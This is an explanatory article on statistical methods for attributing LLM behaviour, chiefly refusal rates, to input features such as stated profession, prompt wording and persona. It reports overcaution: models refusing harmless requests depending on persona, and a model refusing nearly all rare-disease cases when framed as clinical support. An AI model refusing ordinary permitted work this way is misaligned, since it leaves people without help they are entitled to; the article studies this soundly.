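# Attributing differences in AI behaviour to features of the input: methods and causal assumptions

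## What does it mean to say that a feature of the input caused a behaviour?

A large language model is a program that receives text and continues it. A chat assistant built on such a model may answer a doctor's question but decline the same question from a stranger. Attribution is the attempt to trace such differences to features of the model's input. Its main ideas come from statistics, especially the study of medical treatments, where researchers had to work out when a difference between two groups of patients counts as an effect of the treatment.

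Even one fixed input does not settle the answer. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and usually draws the next token at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the common rule:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

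The temperature $T$ controls how widely probability is spread across the possible tokens. A low value puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token, and a high value gives the others more of a chance. Each token drawn joins the input for the next step, so an early difference can grow into a different answer. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that a run is repeatable if the engineer also fixes the state of the random-number generator and the computing conditions. A repeatable run is still one draw among many possible ones.

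Refusals vary enough between runs that the answer to "does the model refuse this prompt?" is usually a rate. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. Each model switched between refusing, complying and partly complying at least once on 18 to 28% of the requests. Some switches remained at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token. Larsen attributes these to rounding in the graphics processors and to errors by the model that graded the answers.

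A *behaviour measure*, written Y, is the number recorded for an output. Here, Y is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The rule used to assign this number can affect the results. When Larsen graded the same answers from one model with two graders, the share of requests with a flip was 32% under one and 27% under the other.

A *feature* is any property of the input or its context that can vary, such as the topic, the wording, the user's stated job or the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) asked 41 models for recommendations on 19 psychiatric cases and varied one feature, the speaker, by writing each case in the voice of a clinician, a caregiver and a patient. The models advised consulting a professional in 66% of replies to the clinician's version and 95% of replies to the other two.

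### An invented assistant

The following numbers are invented, and they stay the same throughout. An assistant receives medical questions, some low-risk (how long does a cold last?) and some high-risk (how much of this sedative is too much?). Some users state a medical profession and some do not. The assistant refuses at these rates:

| | No profession stated | Profession stated |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk question | 5% | 5% |
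| High-risk question | 60% | 40% |

Suppose for now that the four kinds of prompt are equally common, which makes the overall refusal rate 27.5%. How much stating a profession matters depends on which of three questions one is asking, and people often confuse them.

Someone might want to know what share of the variation in refusals comes from the stated profession. Prompts with a profession have an average refusal rate of 22.5% and prompts without one 32.5%. Each average lies 5 points from the overall rate, so the profession accounts for a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. The variance of all four rates is about 0.0556, and the profession's share is therefore 4.5%. Risk takes 91%. The last 4.5% belongs to the combination of the two, since a profession makes a difference only when the risk is high. (These are shares of the variation among *rates*. Among single answers chance enters as well, and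 the profession's share drops to 1.3%.)

A different question is how much the profession contributed to one particular output. A high-risk question from a user who stated a profession has a 40% chance of refusal, compared with 5% for a low-risk question from a user who did not. This 35-point difference has to be divided between the two features. Adding the profession first changes nothing, because the question is still low-risk, but adding it after the risk lowers the chance of refusal by 20 points. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory, averages each feature's effect over the orders in which the features could be added, which gives −10 points for the profession and +45 for the risk.

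Alternatively, one can ask what would happen if the feature were different. Deleting the profession from that same high-risk prompt raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60%, so stating it lowers the rate by 20 percentage points. In a low-risk prompt, stating it has no effect.

So 4.5%, −10 points and −20 points are all correct for the same feature of the same assistant. The variance share has no sign, so it cannot show whether stating a profession helps or hurts. The Shapley value has a sign, but it combines results for the actual prompt with results for prompts nobody sent. Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) used both quantities on the same model in *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, and note that contribution and effect are equal when there is only one treatment. When there are several, interactions make them differ.

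The figures also respond differently to a change in what users ask. If only one question in ten is high-risk and the assistant is unchanged, the profession's share of the variation among rates falls from 4.5% to about 0.5%, but the effect on a high-risk prompt is still −20 points and the Shapley value for that prompt is still −10.

The same difference between share and effect appears in real data. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to answer as one of 15 personas, such as a Muslim or a disabled person, and counted how often they refused harmless requests. When the task was to rate how offensive a text is, refusal rates ranged from 0 to 87% depending on the model, and the researchers concluded that earlier work had overestimated the influence of personas. That conclusion is reasonable as a claim about shares, but adding a persona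 to one of the models, Gemma2-9B, raised its refusals on that task from almost nothing to 13%. A developer who uses that model has to deal with this effect, whatever its share of the total.

### Potential outcomes

The word "cause" in this literature belongs with the question about change. The standard way to make it precise is the framework of *potential outcomes*, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, set out in a form that statisticians still use. Call the feature, edit or training change under study the *treatment*, A. Here A = 1 if the user states a profession and A = 0 if not. For each case there are two potential outcomes: Y(1), the behaviour that would follow if the profession were there, and Y(0), the behaviour that would follow if it were absent. The effect on that case is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect over a population of cases is

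$$E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

where E stands for the average. With equal numbers of low-risk and high-risk questions this comes to (0 − 20)/2 = −10 points. With one high-risk question in ten it is −2. (That the first figure matches the Shapley value is an accident of the equal mix: the Shapley value weights the two cases equally because there are two orders, however common each kind of question is.) Holland warned that an average of this sort may be irrelevant to a given case if effects vary a lot, and the table bears him out, since no question in it has an effect of −10.

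Two of Holland's other points carry over to prompts. First, an effect is always relative to some alternative. The effect of "I am a nurse" compared with silence may well differ from its effect compared with "I am a plumber". Second, a treatment has to be something that each case could have received or not received. On this view schooling can cause a test score, but a student's race or gender cannot, because nobody could have assigned it otherwise. This restriction is looser with a language model, because a researcher who cannot change a user's race can still add or remove a sentence that mentions it, as the persona experiment did. The researcher then measures the effect of the sentence.

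Holland also limited his analysis to the effects of a given cause, rather than the causes of a given effect. The question "How does stating a profession affect refusals?" has a definite answer once we specify the alternative. "Why did the assistant refuse me?" is much harder to answer, because it requires tracing one refusal back to everything that could have prevented it.

With people, even the forward question faces a problem, because nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same case. Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The statistics text *8.2 Problem of causal inference* describes a patient, Joyce, who lives another four years on the standard treatment. She would have died after one year with the new surgery, but her doctors never learn that because they see only the outcome of the treatment she got.

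### Four assumptions

Statisticians work around the missing half by comparing groups, and how far the comparison can be trusted depends on the assumptions behind it. It helps to define the *estimand* first. This is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, such as the average effect of stating a profession over all the medical questions an assistant receives in a month. *Identification* then means showing that the data, together with stated assumptions, determine that quantity. More data cannot replace this step. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automatic grader that favours long answers. If no unbiased human ratings exist, grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased.

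Stith, Rahmani and Cresswell (2026), in *Causal Foundation Models*, list the usual assumptions. Names vary between fields, and so does the grouping.

*Consistency* means that the outcome observed under a treatment is the potential outcome for that treatment. This fails if one label covers several treatments that act differently. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), an experiment on how far models yield to false medical claims, the simulated physician opens by citing board certification, the nurse practitioner cites clinical experience, and the student cites coursework. If an analyst labels all three "medical background stated" and the model reacts to each differently, there is no single Y(1) to estimate.

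*No unmeasured confounding* (also called exchangeability, unconfoundedness or ignorability) means that, among cases with the same measured features, the treatment a case received is unrelated to its potential outcomes. A *confounder* is something that influences both the treatment and the outcome. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 model refused 10 of the 610 conversations in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a set of mental-health conversations for testing models. The refused conversations were mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests in a clinician's voice. Clinicians have reason to ask about medication, so those refusals alone are not enough to tell whether the voice or the topic caused them.

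*Positivity* (also called overlap) means that every kind of case had some chance of receiving each treatment. Suppose a hospital puts the assistant on its staff website, and the site inserts "the user is a clinician" into every prompt. Every staff question in the hospital's records then comes with a stated profession, so nobody can calculate from those records how often the assistant would refuse a staff question without one.

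*No interference* means that the treatment of one case does not change the outcome of another. An assistant with memory breaks this easily: a user mentions on Monday that she is a nurse, and on Tuesday asks a high-risk question without mentioning it. Tuesday's prompt counts as "no profession stated", but Monday's statement may still shape the answer. (Stith and colleagues put no interference and the absence of hidden versions of a treatment under one heading, the "stable unit treatment value assumption", or SUTVA.)

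If all four hold, the average outcome under treatment *a* follows from things an analyst can observe:

$$E[Y(a)] = \sum_x E[Y \mid A = a, X = x]\,P(X = x)$$

Here X stands for the measured features. The formula averages the refusal rates at each level of risk, weighting each rate by how common that level is. For the invented assistant, with risk as the only confounder and its levels equally common, this gives a refusal rate of 22.5% with a profession and 32.5% without.

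### Sending both versions

An important difference between a language model and Joyce is that the developer can freeze the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once training ends. A researcher can then send the high-risk question with the profession and again without it, and record both results. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) did this for politeness. It rewrote each polite prompt as a non-polite one and vice versa, sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo and compared the lengths of the replies. Anesti and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a Bank of England survey on inflation, which it answered as a series of simulated households. The households' average estimate of current inflation was 3.2% with no price news in the prompt and 10.8% when the recent figures for food, energy and other prices were added.

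Anesti and colleagues could observe every simulated household under any treatment, so they could compute Y(1) − Y(0) without half of the data being missing. They say that their analysis therefore need not rely on the potential outcomes framework, but this slightly overstates the point, because that difference is how the framework defines a causal effect.

Holland had already described when one can expose the same thing to both treatments in turn, using a light switch as his example. The response must not depend on when the test happens (temporal stability), and the earlier test must not affect the later one (causal transience). A frozen model meets both conditions if each prompt starts a new conversation and memory is off, but researchers may be unable to keep the model frozen. Of the 41 models that Flathers and colleagues called, only five offered a dated version that they could hold fixed,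 and developers can update some of the others without notice. The assumption of no interference between requests also nearly holds by design, though servers process requests in batches, which can change the output. *LLM-42* (2026) traces these differences to the way the hardware groups its additions, and finds that the content of the other requests does not contribute to them.

Chance is the larger problem. If we ask the invented assistant its high-risk question once with a profession and once without, it refuses only the version without a profession in 36% of such pairs, which matches the direction of the true difference. In 16% it refuses only the version with a profession, and in the remaining 48% the two results agree. The true difference in refusal rates is 20 points, and the standard error of the estimate is 22 points with ten draws of each version and 7 points with a hundred.

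Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, found that this Anthropic model refused 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases when the prompt presented it as a support system for a specialist physician. They then sent the refused cases again in neutral wording, and the model answered 104 of them, or 9.3%. It might have answered some of those 104 on a second try with the original prompt, so 9.3% is not yet an estimate of the wording's effect.

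Even with many draws, the original difficulty remains in three places, one of which is the edit itself. Flathers and colleagues wrote the clinician's cases in clipped chart style with the diagnosis named, and the patient's in casual prose with misspellings. They kept each style constant across all 19 conditions. This makes the conditions comparable, but it also ties style to role, so the gap between 66% and 95% can only be attributed to the two together. Wording alone can change refusal rates substantially. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), requests for a list of providers were never refused, while requests framed around advice or trust were refused 64 to 84% of the time when they concerned doctors or nursing homes.

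In logs of real use, each user sent only one version of the input, for their own reasons, so the analyst faces the same problem as in Joyce's example of the doctors. The problem also arises when the system makes the choice. Frauen and colleagues describe a router that sends harder queries to the larger model, which may then appear to perform worse than the smaller one.

Training changes, the third kind, alter the model, so no single frozen copy can receive both treatments. A developer could train two models that differ in one respect, but Frauen and colleagues point out that full retraining for every candidate mix of data is often infeasible. Comparing existing models requires no new training, but it makes the cause of a difference much less clear. When Anesti and colleagues asked successive OpenAI models about inflation with no price news in the prompt, the average answer rose by about 3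 percentage points for each later year of release. They suspect that later rounds of training included news of the 2022 price surge, but the models also differed in other ways.

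## How much of the variation comes from the prompt, the model and chance?

Some of the variation in the invented assistant's refusals comes from chance, and would remain if every user sent the same prompt. The *law of total variance* separates this part from the differences between prompts. With P for the prompt,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid P]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid P)]$$

Var(E[Y | P]) is the variance in refusal rate across prompts. E[Var(Y | P)] is the variance among repeated answers to the same prompt, averaged over the prompts.

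For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the variance among repeated answers to a prompt is p(1 − p), where p is the refusal rate for that prompt. This gives 0.0475 for each of the two low-risk prompts and 0.24 for each of the two high-risk prompts, or 0.1438 on average when the four are equally common. The variance of the four refusal rates is 0.0556. The total variance is therefore 0.1994, of which 28% comes from differences between prompts and 72% from chance.

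Those percentages describe single answers. If an analyst instead averages ten answers to each prompt, the variance due to chance falls to 0.0144 and the prompts' share rises to 79%. An analyst who sends each prompt only once cannot separate the variance due to prompts from the variance due to chance, and may attribute the whole 0.1994 to the prompts. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) warn in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* that most evaluations run this risk, because they send each prompt once and treat the output as the model's behaviour under that prompt.

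### Questions, wordings and repeats

Applying the law twice gives three parts. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how much rewording affects benchmark scores, divides the variance in correct answers into the difficulty of the question, the effect of its wording and the variation between runs. With D for the question and P for the wording,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid D]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid D,P] \mid D)] + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D,P)]$$

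In the invented table, risk can play the part of the question and the stated profession the part of the wording. Risk then takes 25.4% of the variance in single answers, the profession 2.5% and chance 72.1%. (Risk took 91% when the comparison was among refusal rates, because that total left chance out.)

Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, used the same division to test whether models respond to what users want or to how they word it. They wrote 15 questions, each with a blank, such as the income in a request to estimate federal tax, and chose three values for each blank. To vary the wording, they had GPT-4o-mini translate each question through two other languages and back into English. They kept the 50 most dissimilar versions among those that GPT-4o-mini judged equivalent to the original. Each of five open models then answered every version 50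 times for each value, or 7,500 times per question.

For the tax question, the income accounted for 93% of the variance in the answers of Llama 3.3 70B, the wording for 0.3% and chance for 6.5%. For the question of how long it takes to travel to Sydney from a given city, the city accounted for 0.1%, the wording for 9% and chance for 91%. Kunievsky and Evans read a high share for the user's purpose as a sign that the model has a coherent picture of the world. But a tax estimate has to be much higher for an income of $100,000 than for one of $30,000, while a journey to Sydney may take about a day from many different cities. Even a model that answered correctly would produce a low share on the travel question if the chosen cities were all about equally far away.

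### Prompts and models in one design

In these examples the wordings are *nested*, meaning each question has its own wordings. An analyst who nests the profession within risk gets a single figure, 2.5%, that combines the profession's average effect with how that effect depends on risk. A *crossed* design combines every level of one factor with every level of the other, so the analyst can estimate the average effect separately from its dependence on risk.

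Haase and colleagues crossed prompts with models. They gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle and collected 100 responses for each pair, 12,000 in all. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each response, which they call fluency. Their model for the score of response *r* from model *m* to prompt *p* is

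$$Y_{mpr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_p + (\alpha\beta)_{mp} + \varepsilon_{mpr}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α the model's departure from it, β the prompt's departure, (αβ) the extra departure of a particular model on a particular prompt, and ε what differs between repeats. This is a *random-effects* model. It treats the 12 models and ten prompts as draws from larger populations, and estimates how widely each population varies instead of estimating a separate effect for each member. Each estimated variance is a *variance component*. Divided by their total, the components come out as follows (the last fluency figure but one is the remainder after the other three):

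| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Particular pairings of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeats of the same prompt on the same model | 10.6% | 33.7% |

A model's ranking can depend on the prompt. Grok 4.1 ranked first of the 12 models when the prompt called the model the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh on other prompts. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second on every prompt. A developer who switches models therefore cannot assume that the best prompt for the old model will be the best for the new one.

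The same kind of statistical model can also include terms for the item (one question in a benchmark), the language, the company providing the AI model and any combination of these. If an analyst leaves out the combinations, their variance goes into ε, which then no longer measures chance alone.

### Which extra calls reduce the error

Variance components are most directly useful for planning studies. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological measurement, is a method for estimating how far a score would hold for other items, raters or occasions. Researchers estimate the components from a pilot study, then use them in a *decision study* to predict the error of designs not yet run.

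Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies this to language models, including those that developers use as judges to grade the output of other models. Suppose a study averages its scores over N items, V prompt wordings, M models and R repeats. Without Messing's terms for temperature, the variance of the mean score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_p^2}{V} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_{ip}^2}{NV} + \frac{\sigma_{im}^2}{NM} + \frac{\sigma_{pm}^2}{VM} + \frac{\sigma_{\varepsilon}^2}{NVM} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{NVMR}$$

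The subscripts i, p, m and r stand for items, prompts, models and repeats, and pairs of letters stand for combinations. σ²_ε covers the more complicated combinations. The standard error is the square root of the whole sum.

Each component shrinks only when the study averages over more of its own source of variation. With one prompt wording, σ²_p/V is the same for a hundred items as for a million. Messing demonstrates this with 4,676 comparisons of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. Three judge models scored the comparisons under five wordings of the grading instructions. With one judge, one wording and a sample of 2,000 comparisons, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the items alone would contain the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. With 100 comparisons, the interval contained that average more often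 because it was wider. Adding comparisons narrowed it around the result for one arbitrary combination of judge and wording.

The invented assistant shows how a decision study works. Suppose its developer can afford 100 calls to estimate the overall refusal rate, and draws prompts at random from the four equally common kinds. For N prompts with R repeats each, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{0.0556}{N} + \frac{0.1438}{NR}$$

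Sending 100 prompts once each gives a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. Sending ten prompts ten times each gives 8.4 points, and no number of repeats of those ten prompts would bring the error below 7.5. New prompts reduce the error more than repeats do, even though chance accounts for 72% of the variance in single answers, because they help average out both chance and the differences between prompts. Repeats are useful when few prompts are available, or when the aim is to estimate an effect for a particular prompt, such as the effect of deleting the profession from one high-risk question.

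In Messing's data, the best way to spend a measurement budget depended on the task. For AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three judge models graded 141 responses. Differences between judges made up 43.8% of the variance of the mean score, and disagreements between judges about particular responses made up another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% by itself, as did repeated grading, although repeated grades of a single response varied considerably. Averaging over three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

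For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that needs no judge, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the mean. In the decision study, calls therefore went first to new questions, until the pool of 200 ran out, and then to new prompt wordings. Asking every question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error for the same number of calls.

The reliability of these projections depends on the pilot data. Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, withdrew a decision study from an earlier version of the paper. Only three prompts had repeats, and these asked for different things (a description of a brand, its strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation). The study had made projections for more than three prompts without an uncertainty interval.

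### Why the shares differ between studies

Prompts account for 36.4% of the variance in one of these results and less than 0.5% in another. Both figures could be right, because the share depends on the prompts and models tested, the measure and the method of analysis.

The share of variation attributed to prompts may depend most on which prompts are tested. Four of Haase and colleagues' ten prompts were small changes to the plainest one: a rewording, a formatting rule, a new order of information and some spelling mistakes. These scored about the same as the original for originality. The prompts that raised originality were the creative persona, a list of fields to draw ideas from and an instruction to avoid obvious ideas. If the researchers had tested only small changes, the prompts' share would have been close to zero, even with the same models and task.

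Their interval for the share, 35.8% to 37.1%, comes from resampling the responses within each pair of model and prompt, so it describes what would happen if they ran the same ten prompts again. It leaves out the uncertainty from using only ten prompts, which are few for estimating how much prompts in general vary. Even if every prompt's effect were known exactly and the effects followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval for their variance would run from about half the estimate to more than three times it.

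A single prompt can greatly change the share of variance attributed to prompts. Messing's analysis of MMLU used four prompt wordings, which gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the mean. A fifth wording had left out the instruction to answer with a letter. As a result, many responses ran on until the software cut them off. Messing excluded this wording, reasoning that all wordings must ask for the same form of answer. Including it, and counting the cut-off responses as wrong, would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Both figures are correct, but 2.7% applies to an evaluator who will always check the format, while 70% is closer to what someone who writes prompts carelessly would experience.

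Żatuchin's corrected analysis shows the same sensitivity to one language, in this case English. A classifier scored 12,933 responses about 20 brands, in eight languages and from three providers, as positive, neutral or negative. Language accounted for 26.5% of the variance in the scores and brand for 1.5%. Leaving out the English responses reduced language's share to 5.1%, while leaving out any other single language raised it slightly, to between 26.8% and 28.0%.

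When English was removed, the brand's share of the variance rose to 2.2% even though its absolute variance fell by nearly half, because the total fell by 65%. Shares are hard to compare between models for the same reason. *Partial η²*, a common measure of share, divides the variance due to a factor by that variance plus the residual. *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), which had language models invent financial crises, reports that Llama's scenarios varied four to seven times as much as GPT's at the same requested severity. This extra variation adds to the residual, which lowers the prompt's share for Llama even if the prompt affects both models equally.

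The truck question in Kunievsky and Evans's experiment is an extreme case of how similar-looking shares of variance can correspond to very different absolute effects. When the models were asked how many trucks are needed for a number of boxes, wording accounted for 4.8% of the variance in Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 2.3% in Llama 3.3 70B's. But rewording the question typically moved the smaller model's average answer by about 13 trucks and the larger model's by about a quarter of a truck.

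The shares also depend on how behaviour is measured. Haase and colleagues found that the prompt accounted for 36.4% of the variation in originality but only 4.2% of the variation in fluency in the same responses. They note that none of their prompts asked for more ideas. An instruction to list exactly five would surely have raised the prompt's share for fluency.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, report what seems to be the opposite of Messing's result for MMLU. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of several datasets, including MMLU, and ran them on 11 small open models. In all but two of the models, the template explained more of the variance than the question did. Their models were smaller and mostly older than Messing's, and they also measured a different outcome, the raw score (logit) of the next token rather than its probability.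 A template that added the same amount to every token's score would account for a large share of the variance in logits but would not change the probabilities or the answers. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how much templates change what a user reads.

In Żatuchin's data, the variation may even come from the sentiment classifier. English responses made up an eighth of the total but received 88% of the negative scores. English was also the only one of the eight languages that appeared in the tweets used to train the classifier. The English answers may have been more critical, or the classifier may have recognised criticism better in English, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

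### The order of the terms

When factors are correlated, the result also depends on which one the analyst enters first. Suppose users of the invented assistant mostly state a profession when they ask something risky: 40% of prompts are high-risk with a profession, 40% are low-risk without one, and the other two kinds make up 10% each. If the refusal rates in the table stay the same, the average refusal rate is 33% for prompts with a profession and 16% for those without. If the analyst enters profession first, it accounts for 17.5% of the variation among rates and appears to increase refusals. If the analyst enters it after risk, it accounts for 3.9% and correctly appears to reduce them. The order makes no difference in a balanced experiment, with equal numbers in every cell.

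*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies (procedures such as working step by step or searching through partial solutions) on one model, and 12 models with plain prompting, with 30 runs of each on six tasks. The analysis entered factors in a deliberately fixed order: the task and the system first, then their combination, the item, the combination of system and item, the repeat, and finally the number of tokens used. Token use came last because it depends on the task and the strategy, so if it had been entered earlier, their variance would have been attributed to it.

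These terms together explained 75.2% of the variance for strategies and 73.3% for models. Repeats accounted for only 1.2% and 0.6%, but a repeat term of this kind captures only runs that went better or worse across a whole task. Chance variation on a single item in a single run falls into the residual, which was 24.8% for strategies and 26.7% for models. The residual, about a quarter of the variance, is therefore the better estimate of how much chance contributed to single results. As in Larsen's tests of refusals, results still varied between runs at temperature zero.

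Type III sums of squares measure only the variance each factor explains after all the others have been included, so the order of the factors doesn't matter. Variance that two correlated factors could explain equally well is assigned to neither, so the shares may not add up to the total. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, used this method to compare the effects of language, phrasing and answer format.

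### From a share to a cause

Haase and colleagues decided which prompt each model received, so nothing about the models could have influenced the choice. The differences between the prompts' average scores are therefore effects of the prompts, in the potential-outcomes sense, for these models and this task. But they are effects of each prompt as a whole. The persona prompt assigned an identity, praised it, mentioned people in need of a fresh idea and announced a challenge. Haase and colleagues suggest that it tests whether a model can make use of an identity. A simpler possibility is that mentioning the need for a fresh idea raised originality, since two of their other prompts, which assigned no identity and just asked for unusual ideas, also raised it. We can't use the 36.4% to choose between these explanations.

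"Model" combines even more factors. As Haase and colleagues acknowledge, it includes the architecture, the training data, the later training for helpfulness and safety, the default settings, any hidden system prompt and the servers. Their 40.9% figure shows that the choice of product matters, but it does not identify anything a developer could change to get the same result.

The prompt can also account for a large share of the variation for a trivial reason. In the study of invented financial crises, it accounted for 87% of the variance in the scenarios' severity. The prompts had stated how severe to make the scenarios, and according to the paper, the figure mostly reflects this instruction.

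Small shares can mislead in the other direction. If a feature appears in a fraction *f* of prompts, independently of everything else, and changes the refusal rate by *d* on average, it contributes a variance of

$$f(1-f)\,d^2$$

For the stated profession, with f = 0.5 and d = −0.10, this is 0.0025, or 1.3% of the variance in single answers. If one prompt in a thousand contained a phrase that made the assistant refuse every time, the phrase would raise the refusal rate from 27.5% to 100% wherever it appeared, yet account for less than 0.3% of the variance. Ranking features by their share of the variance would place the phrase below the profession, and a random sample of a few hundred prompts would probably not contain it.

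A feature's effects can also cancel out across questions. If stating a profession lowered refusals by 20 points on half of all questions and raised them by 20 points on the other half, *d* and the profession's own share of the variation would both be zero. All of its influence would appear under the combination of profession and question. Some measures, such as the total Sobol index, therefore include the variation from a feature's combinations with other features as well as from its average effect.

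## How is the variation divided among features of the input?

The invented assistant's shares of 91%, 4.5% and 4.5% come from a method called *functional analysis of variance*. It writes a model's output as an overall average, plus a term for each feature, plus a term for each combination of features. Let *r* be the risk of the question, *a* whether the user states a profession, and *f(r, a)* the refusal rate. Then

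$$f(r,a) = f_0 + f_R(r) + f_A(a) + f_{RA}(r,a)$$

In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) give a rule for finding each term: hold its features fixed, average the output over the others, and subtract the terms already found for smaller sets of those features. When the four kinds of prompt are equally common, the overall average f₀ is 27.5%. High-risk questions have an average refusal rate of 50%, so f_R is +22.5 points for high risk and −22.5 for low risk. Similarly, f_A is −5 points with a profession and +5 without. For a high-risk question with a profession, these terms add up to 45%. The actual rate is 40%, so the interaction f_RA is −5 points. In each of the other three cells, the interaction is either +5 or −5 points.

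If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance among the refusal rates:

$$0.0556 = 0.0506 + 0.0025 + 0.0025$$

A *Sobol index* is one of these variances divided by the total variance, so the three shares above are Sobol indices. A feature's total index also includes its interactions, and is 95.5% for risk and 9.0% for the profession. The two total indices add up to more than 100% because both include the same interaction.

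Sobol indices describe a whole population of prompts. The Shapley value divides up a single output, and it splits interactions so that nothing counts twice. For feature *i* out of *n*,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[v(S_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_i^{\pi})\right]$$

Here π runs over all the orders in which the features could be added, S is the set of features added before *i* in that order, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that, equivalently, each feature gets its own term plus an equal share of every interaction that involves it. For a high-risk question with a profession, the profession gets −5 − 2.5 = −7.5 points and the risk gets 22.5 − 2.5 = +20. These sum to 12.5 points, the difference between this prompt's refusal rate and the average.

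The profession's Shapley value for the same prompt was −10 points when the prompt was compared with a low-risk question and no profession. A Shapley value always depends on what the analyst compares the prompt with.

### Filling in the absent features

To compute the output with a feature such as a stated profession "absent", an analyst has to put something in its place. This can be a fixed baseline, but the two most common alternatives average over many values. The *interventional* version draws the absent features from their own distribution, regardless of which features are present. The *conditional* version draws them from their distribution among prompts that share the present features. If the features are independent, the two distributions are the same, so both versions give the same Shapley values.

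They come apart when features are correlated, as in the earlier example of users who mostly state a profession when they ask something risky. There, 80% of users who state a profession ask high-risk questions, compared with 20% of an equally large group who do not, and the average refusal rate is 24.5%. For a high-risk question with a profession, the two versions work out as follows:

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
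|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| Profession stated | 22.5% | 33% |
| High risk | 50% | 44% |
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| **Shapley value of the profession** | −6 points | +2.25 points |
| **Shapley value of the risk** | +21.5 points | +13.25 points |

In the interventional version, adding the profession first lowers the rate by 2 points, and adding it after the risk lowers it by 10, for an average of −6. In the conditional version, adding the profession first raises the rate by 8.5 points, and adding it after the risk lowers it by 4, for an average of +2.25.

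The sign flips because users who state a profession are more likely to ask high-risk questions. The chance of a high-risk question rises from 50% to 80% when the user states a profession, and the conditional version attributes some of the resulting refusals to the profession. The interventional version keeps the chance at 50%, as if an experimenter had added the profession to prompts regardless of the question.

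The conditional value is useful for prediction. The assistant refuses users who state a profession about twice as often as other users, so an operator should expect more complaints from them. The interventional value describes how the assistant responds to its input, and it correctly shows that stating a profession reduces refusals. However, the effect on this prompt is −20 points, not the interventional value of −6.

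### The case for each version

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for the interventional version on causal grounds. They distinguish the real characteristics of a person or object from the values that enter the algorithm. In the world, stating a profession and asking a risky question may have a common cause, such as working in a hospital. But if an analyst sets the inputs directly, that cause no longer matters, because the output depends only on the inputs. The average output after setting some inputs is then

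$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$$

where *do* marks values that someone sets, as opposed to values that someone merely observes, and S̄ stands for the remaining features, which keep their usual distribution. This is exactly the interventional version. An analyst can compute it without knowing how the features influence one another in the world.

Their simplest example is an algorithm that returns its first input and ignores its second. Both inputs are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they always match. When both are 1, the output is half a point above average. The conditional version assigns a quarter of a point to each input, while the interventional version assigns zero to the ignored input. An auditor who used the conditional version could wrongly conclude that an assistant responds to a stated profession.

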